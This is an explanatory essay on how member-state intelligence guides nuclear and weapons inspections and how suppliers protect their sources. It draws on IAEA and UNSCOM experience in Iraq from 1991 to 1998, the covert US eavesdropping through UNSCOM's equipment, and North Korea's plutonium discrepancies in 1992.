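# National intelligence as a trigger for inspections, and the protection of its sources

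## Why inspectors need national intelligence and why states hold it back

An inspectorate is an international body that checks on site whether states are keeping an agreement. It often learns where to look from its member states' intelligence services. In 2019, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited a warehouse at Turquzabad, on the edge of Tehran, that Israel had publicly named as a hidden nuclear store. They found particles of man-made uranium there. In June 2025, Rafael Grossi complained in the *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* that Iran had still not given a technically credible explanation for the particles.

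A government may give inspectors a set of coordinates, a photograph, a copied document or a spoken briefing. The IAEA usually calls this third-party information; "member-state intelligence" is a plainer name for the part that secret services collected. It becomes a trigger when it leads the inspectorate to ask for access to a particular place. The government that supplies it may be mistaken or have a quarrel with the state it accuses, and it seldom explains how it knows. Inspectors therefore have to decide how far to act on claims whose origin they cannot examine.

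### What inspectors can do by themselves

The IAEA promotes civilian nuclear technology and verifies that states do not use it to make weapons. Its main tool is safeguards, the accounting and inspection of nuclear material under agreements with states. Grossi said 191 states had such agreements in force. A state declares its nuclear material and facilities. Inspectors then count, weigh and measure the material, install seals and cameras, and compare their findings with the state's records. The IAEA reports that its staff carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2024, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. In 144 states, a further agreement called the Additional Protocol also gives inspectors short-notice access to places beyond the declared facilities, which the agency calls complementary access.

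Inspectors can also take environmental samples. Work with uranium sheds dust, and some of it settles in cracks and on ledges that cleaning misses. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth or collects soil, and a laboratory searches the sample for microscopic particles and measures their isotopes. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent of the fissile isotope uranium-235, so a particle with a larger share came from enrichment. Inspectors can therefore find evidence of what equipment was used for even after a state has removed all of it.

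A state can counter inspections by sanitising a site, which means clearing, cleaning or rebuilding it so that inspectors find nothing. The IAEA (2025) noted in a report on Iran that Lavisan-Shian, a site in Tehran that inspectors reached in 2004, had been cleared and levelled so thoroughly in 2003 and 2004 that the agency later saw "no verification value" in going back.

An inspectorate can also question the accused state, compare the answers with earlier declarations, read the scientific literature and buy satellite pictures. Even access to the pictures depends on the goodwill of governments. In 2026 the American company Planet Labs told its customers that the US government had asked all providers to withhold images of the Iran conflict region indefinitely, Dawn reported.

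An inspectorate cannot tap a telephone, recruit a clerk in a ministry or search the 1.6 million square kilometres of Iran. It needs permission to enter a country, and war or refusal can end its work there. The IAEA (2026) told its board in June that it had stopped all field verification in Iran in February because of the fighting and had since carried out one routine inspection, at the Bushehr power plant. Overhead imagery also has limits. Bowen, Dover and Goodman point out in *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation* that the size and layout of a building allow some inferences, but that somebody still has to discover what goes on inside it, and that states hiding weapons work build underground or use plants that also have an innocent purpose.

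Iraq had concealed a massive nuclear weapons programme from IAEA inspectors, and its exposure after the 1991 Gulf War changed the agency's task. Hibbs (2012) recounts in *Intel Inside* that the IAEA has since turned increasingly from routine inspection of what states declare to searching for what they do not, and has relied more on information from others. Most of that information is public. The rest is the hardest to handle, but it can include a specific location to inspect.

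### Complementary strengths, and what each side risks

James Acton, a nuclear policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, has made the fullest case for cooperation between intelligence agencies and inspectorates. In *International Verification and Intelligence*, Acton (2014) observes that both assess whether states comply with arms control treaties, and that each is good at what the other does badly. Agencies are flexible and better able to find the first signs of hidden activity, but they need inspectors to follow up those signs on site. Inspectorates have the legitimacy to gain access to sites and confirm or disprove an allegation, but they need to know where to look. Acton concludes that sharing intelligence is critical to effective verification, and he notes that arms control agreements generally allow it.

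Inspectors need tips from intelligence services, but they also provide a check on what those services conclude. The historical studies that Bowen and colleagues introduce suggest that the United States has more often been wrong than right in predicting when a country might acquire a nuclear capability. Patricia Lewis argued in a commentary on nuclear disarmament that, without the information verification provides, one, two or three national agencies would be left to judge who had broken a treaty. She gave the hunt for Iraqi weapons in 2003 as an example.

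Giving inspectors their own intelligence service might end this dependence. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a former head of the CIA's department for weapons of mass destruction, proposed this in the Washington Institute's *Preventing Nuclear Terrorism* (2009). Governments would second a small core of intelligence officers to the IAEA, and an operational team would penetrate the black market in nuclear material. The idea has some appeal against smugglers, but using it against states would sacrifice the asset that Acton counts on, because a government that suspects inspectors of recruiting its officials has a respectable reason to keep them out.

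Inspectors therefore continue to use national intelligence, which creates risks for both sides. Intelligence agencies risk exposing their sources and methods, meaning the people, devices and techniques by which they obtain information. Mowatt-Larssen expected intelligence officials to worry about this and conceded that they had reason to, because nobody could prosecute an IAEA employee for leaking secret intelligence. The IAEA risks its reputation for impartiality. According to Bowen and colleagues, its use of intelligence is contentious mainly because other states distrust the motives of the governments that supply it. Hibbs adds that careless vetting would damage the IAEA's technical and political credibility, and that governments will cooperate only if they trust the IAEA to handle such information properly.

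A subtler danger arises when inspectors tell the supplier what they found, because this helps a secret service test its sources on another state's territory. Tariq Rauf and Robert Kelley, two former IAEA officials whom Jenkins quotes at length in *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices*, insist that the agency must not become a "feedback loop" of this kind. But some feedback is unavoidable, because the agency reports its main findings to its board, on which several likely suppliers sit.

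These risks help to explain why states and inspectorates have used their strongest powers so little. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another of a violation can demand a challenge inspection. Acton (2011) notes in *Verification Challenges* that no member did so in the convention's first fourteen years, although some, particularly the United States, had accused others of keeping banned capabilities. Some members feared that others would retaliate by demanding inspections on their territory, and all sides fear an inspection that finds nothing. Acton also observed that inspections are only as useful as the information that guides them, yet states that hold such information are often unwilling to share it, and others object to any use of intelligence in international verification.

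He proposed making such inspections routine to reduce the dread of them, so that an empty site would embarrass nobody. He also proposed building trust between agencies and inspectorates to overcome the unwillingness to share intelligence. In their introduction to the journal issue that carried his proposals, Bowen and colleagues called the barriers "pretty formidable" and doubted that much would change soon.

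### The disclosure dilemma

The political scientists Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that states often want to reveal what they know about another state's violations but hold back for fear of revealing how they know it. Their reluctance may look like mere habit in organisations that classify everything, but an accuser has to choose between proving the violation and protecting the source.

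Both releasing intelligence and withholding it have caused problems for American presidents. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, John F. Kennedy released U-2 spy plane photographs of Soviet missiles on the island. The photographs were conclusive, but Good Authority's *The Trump administration is revealing U.S. intelligence operations* reports that, according to declassified memoranda, releasing them did considerable damage to sources and methods. The same article describes an American accusation made without the details, after which allies in the Middle East, Germany and Japan complained in public.

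A hypothetical case shows how the damage happens. Suppose 4,000 people in a state know that a certain site exists, including guards, drivers, builders and the clerk who pays the electricity bill. Of these, 200 know what is done there, and nine have read a particular report on the work. One of the nine has photographed the report for a foreign intelligence service, whose government now wants an inspectorate to act.

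If the government gives inspectors only the location and the state finds out, the state's counterintelligence officers have 4,000 people to consider. They cannot even be sure there is a spy, because a satellite might have found the site. At five interviews a day, they would need 800 working days, which is more than three years. If the government adds that technicians cast uranium metal in the second hall, which a satellite could not see through the roof, the source is one of the 200 people who know this, unless someone intercepted a message. Interviewing them would take 40 days. If the government hands over a copy of the report itself, the state has to interview only the nine people who read it, which would take two days. If the state gave each reader a copy with slightly different wording, it can tell whose copy was leaked without interviewing anyone.

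Several disclosures together can also reveal more about a source than each does alone. Suppose nine people had read the first document the government passed on, and a year later it passes on a second that twelve people have read. If only two people had read both, and the same person supplied both, only those two remain suspects. A service that refuses to release something apparently harmless may be considering what it has already released or hopes to release later.

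This creates a dilemma because the evidence also becomes more valuable at each of these steps. With only a location, inspectors can ask for a visit but hardly know what to look for when they arrive. With the description, they know to swab the second hall and ask about the furnace. With the report, they could check letterheads, dates and technical figures against other papers and question the scientists it names about its contents. Suppliers try to compromise by altering the evidence before they share it. Hibbs notes that a government which gives the IAEA photographs will degrade them beforehand, and that this makes them harder to authenticate. Blurring a picture hides how good the camera was, and retyping a report hides which copy leaked, but both remove details an examiner would want to study.

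Carnegie and Carson argue that a properly equipped international organisation can ease the dilemma by analysing and acting on sensitive information while keeping it secret. In the invented case, the government gives the location and the description to a few officials in confidence, and inspectors swab the second hall. If they find uranium, the inspectorate has its own evidence, which it can show its members without mentioning the report or the nine people who read it.

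The method is limited because inspectors must name the site when they request access, which alerts the state that somebody has given it away. The state can then start removing evidence, and the longer it can delay the visit, the more it can remove. If inspectors ask to go straight to the second hall, they also reveal that they have a description of the site. They can disguise their interest by asking to see the whole site, but this takes more time and causes a bigger dispute over access.

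### Four separate questions

Disputes about intelligence in inspections tend to run together four questions that call for different evidence:

1. Is the information enough to ask for access?
2. Is it authentic?
3. Is it true?
4. May the accused state see it?

A request for access needs the least evidence, because the visit itself tests the claim. Coordinates that match a building on a commercial satellite image, and a plausible activity there, may be enough. But the standard must be high enough to prevent any member state from sending inspectors wherever it likes, since every fruitless visit makes the next request harder to defend.

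Authenticating a document means establishing that it is what its supplier claims, by confirming who wrote it and when, and that nobody has altered it since. A genuine document can still contain false statements. The official who wrote it may have exaggerated his progress to please a minister, or described an experiment that nobody went on to perform. A forged document can also contain accurate details, such as a real address, because a skilled forger will include them.

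To judge whether a claim is true, inspectors need corroboration, meaning support that does not depend on the claim's own source. If two governments pass on the same defector's story, they supply one piece of evidence, though it may look like two. Uranium particles from the inspectors' own swabs are much better corroboration. An empty building is hard to interpret because it fits a false tip and a thorough cleaning equally well, so inspectors then have to look for signs of cleaning. Crisis Group quotes Yukiya Amano, Grossi's predecessor at the IAEA, assuring critics that the agency "does not take any information at face value" and weighs it against everything else it has. Outsiders had to take this assurance on trust. Jenkins records that Russia's representative, Grigory Berdennikov, objected to this in 2014 and asked the agency to disclose the origin of any information it had not gathered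 through its own inspections and to defend that information in open discussion before its board.

Berdennikov was asking for the one thing that the supplier in the invented case cannot give, but he had a fair reason to ask. According to Rauf and Kelley, a government usually passes intelligence to the IAEA through a special assistant in the director general's office or the head of safeguards, or in a closed briefing at its embassy. They found no established process for showing it to the accused state afterwards. They preferred the procedure for chemical weapons, in which the accuser presents its case to an executive council of member states and the accused can answer. An innocent state needs to see the document against it to point out errors such as a wrong letterhead or an official who had already retired. But showing the document to a guilty state reveals how much its accusers know, which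 lets it adjust its explanations and look for the source among nine people it can interview.

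## Iraq, 1991–1998: inspections guided by intelligence

An accused state can usually refuse or delay an inspection. Iraq lost that right in 1991, after an American-led coalition drove its army out of Kuwait. On 3 April, the UN's *Security Council resolution 687* (1991) set the terms of a ceasefire. Iraq had to surrender its chemical and biological weapons, its ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres and anything it could use to make nuclear weapons. It had 15 days to declare what it held, and economic sanctions would continue until it complied.

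The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy the missiles and the chemical and biological weapons, and gave the nuclear work to the IAEA. UNSCOM could also designate sites that Iraq had not declared, for inspection by its own teams or the IAEA's.

The resolution left the inspectors' rights vague, so UN officials wrote them out and asked Iraq to agree. In *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*, Tucker (1996) recounts that Iraq called these rights an infringement of its sovereignty but gave way on 14 May 1991, under an implicit threat of renewed war. Inspectors could now go anywhere in the country without notice, and Iraq could not refuse them. They could demand and keep documents, question people, take photographs and samples, install cameras and fly overhead. Tucker, an American arms control specialist who had served as an UNSCOM inspector,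 considered this the most intrusive inspection regime yet put into practice.

### The calutrons, June 1991

Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, formed an Action Team for Iraq on 15 April with six members, two of them clerks. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, describes how little the team knew at the start. IAEA inspectors had gone twice a year to Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, but the areas they saw covered little more than a quarter of the site. Governments knew a little more and passed on edited versions of what they knew. This information suggested a hidden programme to enrich uranium with centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at great speed to separate its isotopes.

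The first inspectors reached Tuwaitha in mid-May and found it in ruins. Coalition bombs had hit every important building. Iraqi workers had removed the equipment, wrecked some buildings further and scattered debris from elsewhere to hide what had been done there. At Tarmiya, where Iraq claimed to make transformers, the inspectors noticed an enormous power supply and many identical electrical cabinets, which were inconsistent with that claim. They photographed the buildings but went home unable to explain what they had seen.

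In the following weeks, reconnaissance photographs showed that as soon as the team had left, Iraqi crews had dug up large disc-shaped objects from a spot outside Tuwaitha and taken them away. American analysts could not tell what the discs were. According to Tucker, a human source identified them as magnets from calutrons. A calutron sends a beam of uranium ions through a magnetic field, which bends the path of uranium-235 more sharply than that of the heavier uranium-238, so the two can be collected separately. The United States had enriched uranium this way in the Manhattan Project, its wartime bomb programme, and had then given up the method, which may be why nobody was looking for it in Iraq. Veterans of that work now studied the inspectors' photographs of Tarmiya and began to explain the cabinets and the power supply.

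A second team, of 18 people, started work on 22 June. It had information that Iraq had moved the equipment to an army barracks at Abu Ghraib. Guards turned the inspectors away on 23 June and again on 25 June. The United Nations recorded that the equipment was gone when the inspectors got in on 26 June. That evening the American delegate complained to the Security Council that the inspectors at one point had to step aside to let Iraq's heavy moving equipment enter the site, according to the UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Nine Hundred and Ninety-Fifth Meeting* (1991).

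Two days later the inspectors had traced the equipment to a military camp at Fallujah, and this time they arrived without warning. David Kay, an American on the IAEA's staff, had just taken over as chief inspector. Thorne writes that while the guards argued at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two others drove after it through village markets and onto a motorway. They caught up with nearly a hundred heavy vehicles, some with loads exposed because the crews had left in a hurry, and photographed them in detail. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported a complaint by Iraq's ambassador to the UN that some inspectors were behaving like "a colonial power".

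In the IAEA's *Rapport global sur les deux premières inspections des capacités nucléaires de l'Iraq* (1991), the inspectors concluded that Iraq had been running an undeclared enrichment programme using calutrons. They estimated that one hall at Tarmiya had room for about a hundred calutrons and would have started operating within six to 18 months. On 7 July Iraq gave the next team a list of hidden equipment. That month it also declared nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported to the IAEA.

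The tip was convincing because an informant could have invented a story about magnets but could not have arranged for the wiring at Tarmiya to match it. The outcome then depended on how quickly inspectors reached a site. Iraq had cleared the barracks at Abu Ghraib during a three-day delay, but at Fallujah the inspectors arrived as the lorries were leaving.

The American delegate also told the Council what kinds of evidence his government held, including statements from a former Iraqi nuclear official and photographs, some of which members had seen. A source who has left his post is easier to mention than one who still holds it.

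Tucker found that Iraqi officials tried to work out how much the inspectors knew and then admitted to roughly that much, so Iraq's declarations came to resemble Western intelligence assessments. Iraq learned from what its accusers disclosed, so if the inspectors revealed everything they knew, they could no longer use it to test whether the next declaration was honest.

### The car park, September 1991

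In September intelligence led the sixth nuclear team, again under Kay, to two buildings in central Baghdad that Iraq had secretly used for designing a bomb. The mission began on 22 September. Within two days the inspectors had found a large quantity of papers and taken most of them. Thorne attributes the find to a security lapse. By then Iraqi troops were holding the team in a car park. Iraq would let the inspectors go if they left the papers behind, but they refused and stayed until 28 September. During the standoff Kay gave live interviews to CNN by satellite telephone.

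One of the papers was a progress report on an implosion bomb, in which conventional explosives squeeze a core of nuclear material until it can sustain a chain reaction. Iraqi scientists had been developing the initiator, the part that releases neutrons to start the reaction. They had calculated how a simple implosion would behave and had begun work on detonation and firing systems. Payrolls and organisation charts showed that the programme was large and well funded. In June the inspectors had proved that Iraq was learning to enrich uranium, and now they could prove that the uranium was for a bomb.

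These papers were much easier to authenticate than a document handed over by a government, because the inspectors had found them on the programme's own premises and did not have to take a secret service's word for where they came from. Iraq's reaction also counts against the possibility that somebody had planted a file there. In the United Nations' *Letter dated 24 September 1991 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (1991), Iraq complained that the team had exceeded its mandate by photocopying personnel files, an unlikely complaint if the files were forged. In October Iraq admitted to research on nuclear weapons, and an inspection report circulated by the United Nations mentions an Iraqi letter confirming that the documents were valid.

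Inspectors could also question Iraqi officials about the papers without exposing anyone, because only the tip about the buildings had come from a secret source. But the officials still gave vague answers to a later team, especially when its questions drew on the seized reports, according to another published United Nations report.

The stand-off also did the inspectors lasting harm. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that Kay's team had sent its findings from the car park to the US State Department by satellite telephone, and that the UN later apologised for this. Tariq Aziz, Iraq's deputy prime minister, called Kay a CIA agent. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who chaired UNSCOM, told Gellman (1999) of the Washington Post that he had reacted very strongly in 1991 when American team leaders reported directly to Washington, and had stopped it.

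According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Sleuth Credits Allied Data on Iraq*, Kay told a Senate committee that without the information from the United States and its allies "we would not have been able to operate". Other tips turned up nothing. UNSCOM sent the tenth nuclear team to check whether a state establishment in Salah al-Din province had an underground reactor for making plutonium. According to a report released by the United Nations, the inspectors searched the site and its surroundings in detail and found no underground facility. They lost little more than time, because Iraq had no right to refuse the next visit.

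### How UNSCOM gathered and handled intelligence

UNSCOM sent copies of Iraq's declarations to about 60 governments for comment, and some replied with details of places that Iraq had left out. A few governments also shared satellite photographs, drawings based on them and reports from defectors, but with conditions. Tucker explains that they showed the satellite photographs only to the chairman's office and the chief inspectors, to keep the sharpness of the images secret. UNSCOM's analysts could not keep the photographs to study.

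To get around this, the United States lent UNSCOM a U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, which flew over Iraq from September 1991. Before each flight, UNSCOM told the American government which places it wanted photographed, and afterwards UNSCOM's analysts received the film to keep. Through these requests, Washington also learned which places interested the inspectors.

An Information Assessment Unit at UNSCOM's headquarters in New York compared inspection results with tips from governments and data from companies that had sold equipment to Iraq. By 1996, according to Tucker, this unit was identifying most of the sites for surprise inspections. A team would study a map drawn from aerial photographs and then travel by a roundabout route, so that its Iraqi escorts could not guess the destination until the last moment. On arrival, the inspectors usually told the workers to stay where they were, while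 helicopter crews watched the perimeter for anyone removing equipment.

Some of the unit's best leads required no secret source. Iraq claimed that only ten scientists had worked on biological weapons before the war, and only on defence against them. UNSCOM noticed that the staff Iraq had named included senior officials and technicians but no middle managers. It eventually established that more than 150 scientists and senior technicians had taken part. At the Al Hakam factory, which supposedly made a bacterial pesticide, inspectors found a dryer that could produce particles too fine to settle on crops but the right size for an inhaled germ weapon.

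UNSCOM also depended on governments for staff. It borrowed hundreds of specialists, often for little more than two weeks at a time. They had instructions to take no orders from any government, but Tucker observed that national interests still influenced many of them, if only unconsciously. Hatt, a British defence official, had been an UNSCOM commissioner for some three years. In *Misunderestimated Arms Control* (2001), he wrote that an inspectorate should expect its intelligence analysts to stay in touch with their old services, and that this contact could bring in new information. He thought the inspectorate should pay the analysts itself so that they knew whom they worked for.

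Jacobs (1999), in *UNSCOM*, argued that UNSCOM was a UN intelligence organisation, although the UN avoided the word "intelligence". Jacobs, who had led biological inspections, pointed out that UNSCOM directed the collection of information, analysed it and delivered the results to those who had to act on them, as any intelligence service does. The description fits, but an intelligence service normally works for one government, whereas UNSCOM was supposed to report on Iraq's banned weapons to the whole Security Council.

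### Hussein Kamel and the hunt for concealment

In June 1995 UNSCOM believed that it had a good overall picture of Iraq's missile and chemical weapons programmes. According to *'Good overall picture' provided of military weapons capabilities*, a summary of UNSCOM's report that month, the remaining gaps in these two fields did not suggest that Iraq was hiding banned weapons, but Iraq had not yet accounted credibly for its biological work.

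Later that year Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. TIME magazine reported that he described an elaborate system of concealment to the CIA. The Special Republican Guard and the Special Security Organization ran the system, and also protected Saddam Hussein and his palaces.

The United Nations (1995) recorded that Iraq had decided to acknowledge an offensive biological weapons programme and that inspectors were now obtaining documents. The IAEA received a 198-page progress report from Al Atheer, where Iraq had planned to design and build its nuclear bombs. The report covered a period up to June 1991 that was missing from the papers from the car park. Iraqi officials had issued it on 10 September 1991, less than two weeks before Kay's team entered the buildings in Baghdad.

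UNSCOM had spent four years in Iraq with unlimited rights of access and had still missed much of this. Kamel's defection therefore gave it good reason to doubt its belief that the work was nearly done. The defection also led the inspectors to try to catch the security units moving material between hiding places, which required listening to what those units were saying.

### The eavesdropping

TIME reported that Scott Ritter, a former US Marine and a leading UNSCOM inspector, persuaded the Israeli intelligence service Mossad to provide radio scanners. Inspectors carried them around Iraq in backpacks and recorded the security units' radio and mobile phone traffic. British specialists worked through thousands of hours of conversation, 99 per cent of it useless. By the end of 1997, Richard Butler, an Australian diplomat who had succeeded Ekeus, and his colleagues worried about what would happen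 if the Iraqis searched a team member.

The Americans offered to automate the eavesdropping. In March 1998, according to TIME, agents of the US Defense Intelligence Agency entered Baghdad as members of an UNSCOM team and hid listening devices in the city. The devices sent what they picked up by satellite to the National Security Agency in Maryland, whose computers searched it for key words. UNSCOM's leaders knew about the eavesdropping on Iraq's concealment efforts, but the results now went first to an American agency.

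The press revealed this operation in January 1999. American officials said they had spied only to help the inspectors, and an exasperated White House aide told TIME that spying on Iraq had been UNSCOM's whole purpose. This defence has some force, because the security units were hiding what Iraq was obliged to disclose. But those units also guarded Saddam Hussein. Officials conceded that the devices had recorded information that could help to track his guards and select bombing targets, though they called the contribution modest. One senior intelligence official suggested that they could not be expected to ignore what they heard.

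On 2 March 1999 Gellman described a separate operation to which this defence could not apply. He reported that American intelligence services had used UNSCOM for three years to eavesdrop on the Iraqi army, and that UNSCOM had neither authorised the eavesdropping nor benefited from it.

The operation used UNSCOM's cameras. Inspectors had begun installing them in 1993, eventually at more than 300 factories and research sites, and at first had to drive out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM started sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. According to Gellman, the American technicians who built and maintained the system were intelligence operatives who had hidden extra antennas in the stations. The antennas intercepted microwave links between Iraqi commanders and their troops, which run in a narrow beam from hilltop to hilltop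 and are hard for aircraft or satellites to intercept. One inspector said that UNSCOM had no interest in how an Iraqi army corps rotated its troops.

An American official told Gellman that Washington had not wanted to rely on a multinational body that might stop operating. Washington therefore told neither Ekeus nor Butler. The CIA did inform their American deputy, Charles Duelfer, so that headquarters staff would not interfere. Officials had considered the danger that discovery would discredit international arms control, but judged discovery unlikely.

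They were too optimistic. Some of UNSCOM's technical staff noticed unexplained radio bursts from the ground when the U-2 passed overhead. An Iranian agent in Baghdad also noticed the encrypted signals and told Tehran that the Americans might be running an interception operation from the UN's headquarters there. The British intercepted his message and in May 1997 asked the National Security Agency for an explanation, but got none.

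Gellman relied on government documents and on officials who would not be named, so outsiders cannot fully check his account. Ekeus did not believe it. He argued that the relay stations stood in the open and that Iraqi counterintelligence officers, who constantly took them apart, would have spotted anything that did not belong. This is a serious objection, but the technicians' employers specialized in hiding equipment from such people. Butler's spokesman said that he had "no knowledge of these matters". Associates reported that Butler said in private that if the story was true, he and Ekeus had been played for suckers. Springer reports in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, also denied any knowledge. The three denials are consistent with Gellman's report that the Americans kept the operation from UNSCOM.

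The American government's response gives the story more support. In January a senior official had assured reporters that Washington had put nobody on UN teams to act as its agent. When Gellman asked again, spokesmen for the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department declined to repeat any categorical denial. The State Department's spokesman said he could not comment on the intelligence question, but added that Iraq was a unique case and that nobody needed to see UNSCOM as a precedent.

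Ritter, who had resigned from UNSCOM, also accused Washington. In a talk summarised in the Washington Institute's *Disarming Iraq* (1999), he accepted that Iraq's obstruction had forced UNSCOM into extraordinary efforts to obtain information. But he objected to what his government had done with those efforts, and concluded that "the United States perverted the UNSCOM process". Ritter was not a detached witness, since he had procured the Israeli scanners himself and was answering accusations of espionage. His complaint is nevertheless consistent with what American officials had admitted to TIME about the bombing targets.

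### What ended UNSCOM

UNSCOM withdrew its staff from Iraq on 16 December 1998 because Iraq was not cooperating, and American and British aircraft began bombing the same day. Iraq then refused to let the inspectors back in. The first newspaper reports of the eavesdropping appeared in January 1999, so they cannot have caused the end of the inspections.

Iraqi obstruction and divisions in the Security Council had been weakening UNSCOM for years. In February 1998, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait*, Annan agreed to special procedures for inspecting eight presidential sites. This was already a retreat from UNSCOM's right to inspect any site without notice. Hatt attributes UNSCOM's decline mainly to the Council, where some permanent members had mixed motives. Once they showed their disagreements, UNSCOM became less and less effective until it could not function coherently.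 Hatt also faults the sanctions because they gave Iraq no reward for partial compliance. The American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, had further weakened Iraq's incentive to comply in 1997 when, as Ritter recalled, she said that sanctions would last until Saddam Hussein was gone.

The spying hurt UNSCOM by making it harder for it to return. Iraq had been calling inspectors spies since 1991, and UNSCOM's supporters could dismiss this as an excuse for obstruction. After March 1999 they had to concede that it was partly true. China, France and Russia already wanted to replace UNSCOM with a less confrontational body, TIME reported in January, and Russia called for its abolition. These governments could now make their case by pointing to what the Americans had done, without having to defend Iraq. Gellman's judgement that the deceptions "eventually helped destroy" UNSCOM is fair if they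 are taken as only one of the causes. Without the hidden antennas Iraq would probably still have kept the inspectors out after the bombing, but UNSCOM would have had a better claim to go back.

UNSCOM had a strong record to support such a claim. According to British figures cited by Hatt, it had destroyed or made harmless 48 Scud missiles and 690 tonnes of chemical agents, among much else. Hatt notes that this was more than the 1991 bombing had achieved.

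On 27 March 1999 a panel reviewing Iraq's disarmament for the Council delivered its report. Celso Amorim, a Brazilian ambassador, chaired the panel, and 14 of its 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA. Springer reports that the panel found that the bulk of Iraq's banned programmes no longer existed but wanted inspections to continue and, if anything, become more intrusive. It also recommended that inspectors should, wherever possible, be UN employees instead of experts on loan from governments, and that monitoring should serve only to carry out the Council's resolutions.

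Following this advice, which came before the Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, would have made it clearer whom the inspectors worked for. It could also have made experts harder to recruit, because people who know how to build a nuclear weapon mostly work for governments that have one. The IAEA had needed veterans of the Manhattan Project to interpret its photographs of Tarmiya. A UN salary would not have stopped the CIA from confiding in the American deputy chairman, and UN employees would still have needed someone to build their relay stations.

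## 1992–1997: North Korea, the Yinhe and the rules for acting on intelligence

Iraq had to admit inspectors because it had lost a war, but in North Korea the IAEA worked under an ordinary safeguards agreement. When it received intelligence about hidden sites there in 1992, it had to argue the case for a visit with both North Korea and its own member states.

### Plutonium and waste that did not match

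North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in December 1985. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to make any and to accept IAEA safeguards, but North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. On 4 May it declared its nuclear material and installations, including the Radiochemical Laboratory at Yongbyon, its main nuclear centre. The laboratory was a nearly finished reprocessing plant, designed to dissolve used reactor fuel and separate out the plutonium, which can be used in bombs. North Korea said it had reprocessed fuel there only once, in 1990, when it obtained a small quantity of plutonium from damaged fuel rods.

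Hans Blix, who still headed the IAEA, visited that month and described the visit in a briefing to the Security Council, published by the IAEA (1993). His hosts told him that their only earlier experience was separating a few grams of plutonium in the 1970s. They had then built the Radiochemical Laboratory without first testing the process in a pilot plant. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of recorded conversations from the American government laboratory PNNL, an IAEA inspector called Demetrius recalled that the buildings were bigger than a standard reprocessing plant and that his colleagues felt uneasy.

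The inspectors took many samples, including smears from surfaces. The IAEA had quickly improved its laboratory methods because its inspectors had failed to detect Iraq's programme, and North Korea had not kept up. It let the inspectors swab wherever they asked, although it had no obligation to. "They didn't know how powerful it was," another speaker in the PNNL recordings said.

Plutonium from a reactor is a mixture of isotopes, and their proportions change the longer the fuel stays in the reactor. Reprocessing always leaves some plutonium in the waste, so the separated plutonium and the traces in the waste from one batch of fuel should have the same proportions. One of the isotopes also decays into americium at a known rate, which lets a chemist estimate when somebody last purified the plutonium.

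By July 1992 the results contradicted North Korea's declaration. The plutonium it had presented matched neither the history it had given for the fuel nor the waste. Blix compared the plutonium and the waste to two gloves that do not match, and said that there should be two more gloves somewhere. The mismatch suggested that North Korea had other plutonium it had not declared and other waste it had not shown. The analyses also suggested several rounds of reprocessing, although North Korea admitted to only one. They could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

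Blix acknowledged that first declarations often contain mistakes, which normally disappear when inspectors look more closely. Some minor discrepancies in North Korea did disappear, but the major ones remained after months of questions.

Inspectors had little chance of finding the missing plutonium itself, because a few kilograms take up no more room than a fist. But Blix told the Council that separating each kilogram of plutonium leaves about 200 cubic metres of radioactive waste, so five kilograms would leave 1,000 cubic metres, which a state can only keep in a special store. The inspectors now had good reason to look for an undeclared waste store, but they could not determine its location from their samples.

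### The satellite pictures

In September 1992 North Korea allowed IAEA officials brief visits to two places at Yongbyon that the agency suspected of holding nuclear waste. On 11 September the officials concluded that one had nothing to do with nuclear work, and the IAEA lost interest in it. On 14 September they visited the other, a military-controlled building near the Radiochemical Laboratory. Their hosts said it had one storey, and the officials saw some military equipment inside.

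The IAEA then obtained satellite pictures of the building at different stages of its construction. They showed a lower storey, since hidden by landscaping, with a layout that strongly suggested a store for nuclear waste. Other pictures taken that autumn showed a site across the road from a declared waste store being covered with earth. North Korea had removed the access road and planted trees and shrubs. Blix told the Council only that information about the sites came from "a third party", but according to a historical account from the United Nations, the United States supplied the pictures.

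The inspectors recognised the buried site. It resembled the waste stores that the Soviet Union had helped other buyers of its IRT research reactors build, according to *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon* (2023), from 38 North, a website that studies North Korea. One of those buyers was Iraq, and the IAEA knew the store at Tuwaitha well. North Korea buried its own store in 1992, but a satellite had already photographed it.

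The IAEA could not easily check the pictures against others. Demetrius pointed out that such images were not yet on sale and that intelligence agencies controlled them. The IAEA had to rely on what it already knew, including the Iraqi store and what its officials had seen in the building on 14 September.

The samples made the pictures much more persuasive. A picture of a military building with a hidden basement proves little, because armies put things underground for many reasons. With only the American pictures, it would have been the United States' word against North Korea's. But the IAEA had found by its own measurements that nuclear waste was missing, and the pictures showed two disguised structures, in the right place, of the kind that hold nuclear waste. The samples did not prove that the waste was in either structure, which would have taken a visit and more samples.

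North Korea objected to this use of outside information. When senior IAEA officials came to Pyongyang in January 1993, it refused access partly because the sites were military and partly because the agency had relied on a third party. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the officials answered that the samples, together with information North Korea had itself provided, had cast doubt on the declaration, so the IAEA could not ignore what it had learned about the two sites. This was a good answer because even if North Korea had discredited the American intelligence, it would still have had to explain the plutonium.

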